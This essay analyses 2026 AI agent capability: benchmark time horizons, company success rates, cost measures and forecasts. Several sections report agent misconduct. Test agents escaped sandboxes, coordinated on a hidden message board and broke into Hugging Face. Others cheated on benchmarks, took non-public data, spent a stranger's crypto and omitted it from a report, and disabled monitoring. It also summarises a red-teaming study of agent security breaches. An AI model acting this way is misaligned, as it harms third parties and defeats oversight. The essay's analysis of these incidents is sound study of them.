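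An AI that gets a little better can therefore pass through this range quickly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and o1's was 40, so most of the growth between them may have been of this easier kind. If so, METR's chart overstates the progress of 2023 and 2024 relative to what came later, when models covered the harder stretch from 40 minutes to 12 hours in less time.

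Lewis's argument doesn't count against the horizon as a measure of time. Because an hour is a fixed unit, the claim that AI can now complete tasks 180 times as long as GPT-4 could is meaningful without any scale of capability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the horizon's exponential growth either, and they note that METR's formula makes no use of release dates, so the straight line on the chart isn't built into the method. But it doesn't follow that AI became 180 times more capable, or that the next doubling will be as easy as the last. There could be another flat region between a week and a month, or a steep one, and METR would need tasks of that length to find out.

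## Do the test results carry over to real work?

An AI agent with a time horizon of a working week can't necessarily do a week of somebody's job. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program that scores the result, whereas employees often have to find out what their manager wants and judge for themselves whether they have delivered it. In 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often its agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. The success rates are much lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons, but they are rising quickly.

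### How a test differs from a job

METR acknowledges that its test tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes its list of differences. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. None of the tasks involves other agents with plans of their own, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes heavily. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly describes most AI benchmarks as using tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

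In a test, the agent that moves an online shop to a new payment company would get a copy of the shop and a list of requirements, and hidden checks would test its work. In a real company, the finance department might want refunds handled one way and customer service another. The payment company might take two days to answer an email, and one faulty release could charge thousands of customers twice.

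But complications like these slow people down too. If unclear instructions double the time a person needs, and lower the agent's chance of success only as much as any other doubling would, then the time horizon already accounts for them. Test results mislead only if messiness lowers the agent's chance of success more than the same increase in human time normally does. Witkin's dismissal of the benchmark therefore needs support from results on real work, not just a list of differences.

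### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI published the first figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and followed it with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November. The tasks are ones that researchers gave to coding agents during their own work. In the November figures, a task counts as a success if the agent completed it on its own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
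|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Two of the rates below, for technical questions and for training environments, come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT's account of the November report.

| Kind of task | Success without help |
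|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

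These figures don't fit very well with the idea that agents do best where a program can check the result, which is where reinforcement learning works best. Agents do worst at serving code, which engineers can test, and do well at answering questions, which has no automatic check. Perhaps a good answer needs only a few correct paragraphs, while serving code has to work with a lot of other code and run fast. Failures are also easier to see in code, because a program that crashes is plainly wrong, while a mistaken answer may satisfy the person who asked.

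### How OpenAI counts a success

METR paid people to do its tasks and timed them. OpenAI can't do that for thousands of requests, so the September report relied on estimates of how long a person would have taken. An AI agent (an "agentic classifier") reviewed the sessions to determine which had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, as well as any point on the success-rate chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

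Leaving out uncertain cases can change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier reviews 100 sessions and finds 30 clear successes, 35 clear failures and 35 that it can't classify. The reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%. But the true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all the unclear sessions failed, to 65%, if they all succeeded.

The success rate can also change because researchers delegate a different mix of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may explain part of the rise since March. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of what researchers delegate to half, the overall rate rises from 36% to 52%, though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task. The success rate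 could also understate improvement if people give agents harder problems as the agents get better. In September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level work as the year went on.

Still, success on the longer tasks rose from 13% to 35%, and a change in the mix would have to be large to produce that by itself. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

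According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These claims are compatible, because a system can finish tasks of that length with human corrections along the way. The announcement therefore doesn't mean that the system can do them unsupervised.

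Other companies have released less. For instance, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

### Tasks without an answer key

METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Examples include finding security holes and making a program faster. Agents were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgment or an understanding of what an adversary might do.

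METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, therefore included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

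The summary gives two results for the test-design task that are hard to reconcile. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if a competent proposal is enough to meet the bar but not enough to be useful. Alternatively, the first result might cover all the models and the second only the newest. Either way, the models have apparently got better at designing tests, and the first result is a poor measure of that improvement.

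METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. An expert may need an hour to decide whether one proposed test is any good, and a second expert may disagree.

Another sign of who supplies the judgment is who comes up with the core ideas behind new models. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they identified in GPT-6 Astra, while models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from a few people, but they suggest that models are starting to contribute ideas as well as help implement them.

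### Two research papers

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an outside test by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the same questions and write their own papers. Because the originals were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The researchers, who had spent months on the questions, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

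The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings. Both agents stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

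This failure is different from being unable to do a hard step. Even a doctoral student who programs well would write a bad paper if they abandoned their best idea on the first afternoon and then spent the week qualifying a weak result. The researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they had ideas but got locked into an early decision.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. They acknowledge that this could have influenced the study, and they recruited collaborators with other views partly for that reason. A reader of the essay pointed out that managing a budget or deciding when to change direction may depend as much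 on the harness as on the model. A harness that showed the agent each morning how much time and money it had left might fix the early stopping, but it is less clear what would fix the bad judgment about which ideas to drop.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests agents outside AI research, on real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and architecture. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the 240 projects. This figure predates the models of 2026, so it is now mainly useful as a baseline and as evidence that agents already good at programming could still be very poor at other paid work.

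### When a person is the better buy

Even an agent that succeeds may cost more than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* explains METR's expenditure horizon, which compares what people and agents achieve for the same money. Agents tend to find the easy improvements cheaply and then slow down, while people keep making progress. If H(x) is the improvement a person makes with a budget of x dollars and A(x) is the improvement an agent makes, the expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equal:

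A(x) = H(x)

Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is.

METR estimated the work behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, mostly spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500 per 1%.

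The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. A person would be expected to improve on the record by about 4% for that money. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on it by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The apparent gains of the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimated that the models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

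At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. That is within the range of the time horizons METR measured for leading models in early 2026, though the two measures are not equivalent. So the agents did not do badly on this task by the benchmark's standard. But their contribution is tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of effort that METR estimates people have put into the speedrun.

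The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, although he considered that most of them only adjusted settings. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

The result depends on the human cost, which is very uncertain. If a 1% gain takes people 32 hours instead of 16, the same budget buys half as much human progress and the agents compare better. Newer models have also since overtaken all the ones METR tested. METR measured agents working alone, while researchers normally work with them. In theory, a person who knew when to use an agent should do better than either alone, though METR notes that in some of its earlier work people with AI did worse than people without it.

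### How large is the gap?

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark trends badly overstate what agents can do on real tasks. His main evidence is the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimates this at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google, based on a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate what the benchmarks would predict, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and the rule of thumb that every five points double this length. The predictions are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real-task figures.

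Much of this gap may arise because specialists work faster than the programmers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, that could account for up to a factor of ten, leaving a gap as small as three- or fourfold. Naam's benchmark figure is also a projection. The last 80% horizon that METR measured directly, about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, though that measurement is for an older model from a different company.

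Naam also claims that the gap is growing. A rough way to check this is to fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published rates, treating the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints).

| Rough horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the benchmark's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. These estimates are crude, because the curve is fitted to only two points, the minimum it needs, and the bottom row extends it to tasks far shorter than those in the data. But they suggest why people can disagree about whether real-world autonomy is growing fast, even when they use the same company's figures. Naam emphasises the 80% horizon, where growth is slow,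 while his critics can point to tasks of several hours, where the success rate has at least doubled.

The slow growth at 80% may partly reflect failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of all requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. Naam tries to correct for this, but he has to guess which failures were the agent's fault. He reports that this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions.

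Company data also lag behind the newest models, though probably not by much at OpenAI, whose researchers use its models before release. As OpenAI's warning about delegation shows, the data reflect which tasks people choose to hand over. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap at Google is growing or shrinking.

Naam is right that nobody should take a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do reliably inside a company. His evidence that real progress is slow is weaker, because it depends heavily on the 80% threshold. For work where failures are expensive and hard to notice, though, that threshold is the right one, and even 80% may be too low.

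### Delegating to an agent that often fails

OpenAI's researchers evidently find their agents useful despite a 46% success rate. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, which would pay for two days of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour. For the top tenth of users, the figure was at least $23,000. These figures use list prices, which exaggerate what the agents cost OpenAI. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power, though nobody actually had to make these cuts.

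A simple example shows why. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 15 minutes and checking the result another 15, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. With a 46% chance of success, the expected time is:

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours

Delegating to the agent saves about 53 minutes. With March's success rate of 23%, it would have saved only 11 minutes, so doubling the success rate increases the time saved nearly fivefold. The researcher can also do something else while the agent works, or run several agents at once, as most of OpenAI's researchers now do.

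The time saved depends on how quickly the researcher can spot a failure. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If checking the result took an hour and a half instead of 15 minutes, the expected time would rise to 3.37 hours, and the researcher could expect to finish sooner by working alone.

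## What have deployed agents done on their own?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and that this hardly changed over several months. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users joined. The rise was smooth, even when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Sessions by its own employees support this, since the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But turn length alone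 is a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner even if it works just as independently.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn off these approval requests completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that they now watch for trouble instead of checking every step. The agent stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though nobody has shown that it stops at the right moments.

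Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved less often when the work was complex (67%) than when it was simple (87%), although unnoticed mistakes are most likely to matter in complex work. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

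In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic put average use of these tools at 20 hours per user per week, though that includes time when the user is watching.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi acts unattended on roads where its mistakes can kill people. By early 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in American cities. In an ambiguous situation, one of its cars can send a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path, but the car still steers and brakes itself.

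This arrangement came under strain in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes ask a person to confirm, and so many asked at once that the remote workers fell behind. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. A company where one employee approves the actions of fifty software agents could have the same problem, since whatever confuses one agent may well confuse the rest.

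### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Early in 2026, many people gave agents far more access than a typical coding agent has. OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant with access to its user's apps and data. Moltbook, launched that January, is a social network where only AI agents are meant to post. Bariach reports that over a million agents registered within days. They posted complaints about their owners, manifestos for and against humanity, and creeds for a "Church of Molt".

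It is unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. A security researcher found that Moltbook had no way to distinguish an agent from a person with a script, and a Wired journalist posted there as an agent. Bariach treats Moltbook as a reason to pay attention to behaviour instead of minds, but humans were responsible for some of that behaviour. The posts that did come from agents may also have followed their owners' instructions.

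### Six agents and twenty researchers

Better evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study that ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks on isolated machines. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to Discord, lasting memory and unrestricted use of its machine's command line. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave and found at least ten significant security breaches.

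In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole account. After the researcher approved this twice, Ash wiped its owner's local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

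Another agent refused to reveal its (fictional) owner's Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but then handed over the full email containing the number and bank details. Two agents instructed to keep replying to each other did so for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. Neither had any reason to stop, though the exchange cost little because it used only about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

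The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, even after the researcher described it as a harmless exercise. Another wouldn't alter stored messages, although it was technically able to. An agent called Doug warned a second agent, Mira, that the same researcher was making suspicious requests to both of them, and the two agreed to be more careful.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so their study can't show how often such failures occur. The agents also acted less independently than the study's title suggests. People started most of the actions, and the agents rarely used their scheduling tools to pursue a goal, even when their owners told them to act autonomously. This may be partly because the scheduling software was faulty for part of the study. One owner saw two agents apparently stuck in an endless conversation, panicked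 and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

The main problem was that the agents had wide access and poor judgment. Shapira and colleagues rated the agents' actions at level 4 and their understanding at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent with permission to wipe an email account can do so even if its time horizon is short.

### The attack on Hugging Face

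The most serious known incident involved agents that OpenAI was testing rather than a product that customers were using. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws with a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity.

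| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents take control of Hugging Face servers |
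| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and traces the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, but on the message board they shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI is the main source for what happened in May and June.

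The agents were looking for answers to the test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Many agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had inferred from the test's public documentation that the scoring program would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check the method, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

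Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to grant it. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. One described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking".

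IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's own investigation, which recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took over five days. The agents obtained credentials for several of the company's internal systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Before breaching Hugging Face, they had broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and afterwards they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The damage was small compared with what this access would have allowed.

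### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release and locked away the research model. It built more isolated test environments and cut more of them off from the internet. It now requires automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

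The company also says its new graders reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, as well as for succeeding.

Two checks after the event suggest that ordinary precautions would have made a big difference. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that running the model with ChatGPT's harness and instructions could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The first result probably overstates how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this incident. The second is more informative, although even a hundredth of the original rate could be too high for a company that runs millions of agents.

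### Other incidents

Other organisations besides Hugging Face were affected. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly reported only 27 cases. These numbers measure different things, since one episode can affect many organisations, and an agent can escape a test without attacking anybody.

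SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) adds that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but the Commission wouldn't say when. EU law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst.

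Other cases began with ordinary requests. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes models that were asked to look up public data but broke into the live systems and copied non-public records. Another model ran out of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and didn't mention it in its report. Test cryptocurrency is normally worthless, so the omission is more worrying than the spending. A user who relied on the report would not have known that anything was wrong. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

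Anthropic also reported incidents after reviewing 141,006 test sessions. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network*. A configuration mistake had given the agents internet access they should not have had. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Such similar failures at two competing developers suggest that the cause isn't specific to one company's training.

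### Did the agents need to feel anything?

OpenAI attributes the July attack to four tendencies: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during training. None of these explanations refers to feelings or hostility. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent that broke into the servers "wasn't trying to break things".

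Some of the agents' reasoning sounds emotional. When one of them found working credentials, it wrote "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" Language models learn from human writing, in which people often sound excited about discoveries, so a model could write that whether or not it felt anything.

Comparing agents with each other is more useful, because many of those that joined the attack and those that refused were probably copies of the same model. If so, they had the same capacity for feeling, if any, and that capacity can't explain why they behaved differently. Their tasks, what they had read on the board and chance are more likely explanations. The ChatGPT harness and instructions likewise changed the model's behaviour enormously without changing the model itself. This is what we would expect if an agent's capabilities, goals and access determine what it does.

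The agents may still have felt something, since a model's experiences, if it has them, could vary with its situation. But OpenAI can train agents to stop safely, and measure whether they do, without knowing whether they feel anything.

Ash is a harder case. It had publicly named six researchers without asking them. One of them complained, then rejected every remedy Ash offered. Ash removed the names from its memory files, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other people, until its owner told it to stay. Someone who thought of Ash as a person who felt guilty would have predicted most of this. Shapira and colleagues suggest that Ash acted this way because its training rewarded helpfulness and sensitivity to distress. Both explanations could help predict Ash's behavior, just as Dennett thought it useful to say that a chess program wants to win, but neither shows that Ash felt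 guilty.

### The people who set it up

One could object that we learn more about people than about agents from these incidents. OpenAI chose to test a model's hacking skills with reduced safeguards, on tasks that might have no solution, and without the monitoring it used elsewhere. Its staff had seen warning signs in May. Anthropic misconfigured its tests, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately gave their agents almost unlimited control of their machines. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

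OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. That reply doesn't answer the objection, because several companies can make the same avoidable mistake. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The objection is right about responsibility. Calling the agents "rogue" makes it easy to forget that people decided what to test, what to connect and when to resume after the outage. The objection also supports the view that access matters as much as anything inside the model. However, nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, set up the message board or told 700 agents to work together. If the same people had been as careless with a system that could only answer questions, the only result would have been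 some wrong answers to a test. The harm required both careless people and agents that could act on their own for several days.

Better precautions may not be enough either. According to the Associated Press, Bonta said OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring. On 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its isolated environment again and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

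## How is agentic capability expected to grow?

The simplest forecast extends the trend in time horizons. According to press accounts of METR's latest results, the best agents complete about half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings away. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach that length about 20 months after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, in mid-2028. At seven months, the doubling time METR first reported, they would take about 40 months and reach it around the start of 2030.

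This calculation assumes that the trend holds throughout, that a program can check whether the tasks succeeded, and that an agent is useful even if it fails half the time. Changing the success rate or the kind of task changes the date.

| Tasks and success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | Mid-2028 |
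| METR's tasks, 50% | 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 months | Start of 2030 |
| METR's tasks, 80% | 4 hours, March 2026 | 3.6 months | Late 2028 |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks, 50% | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 5 months | Late 2030 |

The last row uses the rough estimates made earlier from OpenAI's success rates. The 80% horizon on those tasks hardly grew between March and October, and extending that trend gives a date around 2050. Two noisy points can't support a 25-year forecast, but the result shows how much the date depends on which trend one extends.

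The doubling time might also change steadily. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working year after 16 months instead of 20. It would become infinite after 36 months, because the shrinking intervals add up to that total (3.6 / 0.1). If each doubling took 10% longer, the horizon would take 26 months to reach a working year and would stay finite. These curves would be almost impossible to tell apart with a few months of data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) count this among the huge weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons.

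An infinite time horizon would mean that extra length no longer made a task harder for the agent. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR explains how something like this could happen. She points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month's work is easier to split up, and a project that takes years of labour is nearly always a collection of shorter jobs. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others.

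Cotra thinks dividing a project into self-contained parts probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. But agents can write far more documentation than a human team would tolerate. By March 2026 they had built a web browser and a C compiler to precise specifications, work that would take people weeks or months.

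### What has driven the growth

Developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning since 2024. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

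More computing power also helps, partly by making larger models affordable. In May 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company that makes a jump like that gets some of its future progress early, but it can't do so every few months. Todd thought this jump in size was a more plausible explanation for the rapid progress of early 2026 than AI speeding up research at Anthropic.

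Better harnesses can raise an agent's performance without a new model, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. They also allow agents to work in teams, which would matter a great deal if Cotra is right about long projects.

The fourth driver is AI research done with AI. Unlike the others, it grows as the models improve, so progress could speed up further progress. Many signs suggest that AI companies work faster with agents. OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune. Anthropic's engineers were each contributing about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. However, more code and more experiments do not necessarily mean better models, and until November nobody outside the companies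 had been able to check whether the models were improving as a result.

### METR's study of Anthropic

A small team from METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to extracts published by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

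METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) says that the estimate includes three internal models that are better than any the public has seen. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

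Anthropic's acceleration may look large because its earlier progress was unusually slow. If the industry gains 14 points a year and one company speeds up from 10 to 19, that company's pace has risen 1.9-fold but is only 1.36 times the industry's. Epoch's figures for public models show a steady rate of progress from September 2024 to September 2026, with no second acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI puts progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index, which is only 17% above Epoch's rate. So far the evidence for a doubling comes from one company, and partly from models that outsiders can't test.

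METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

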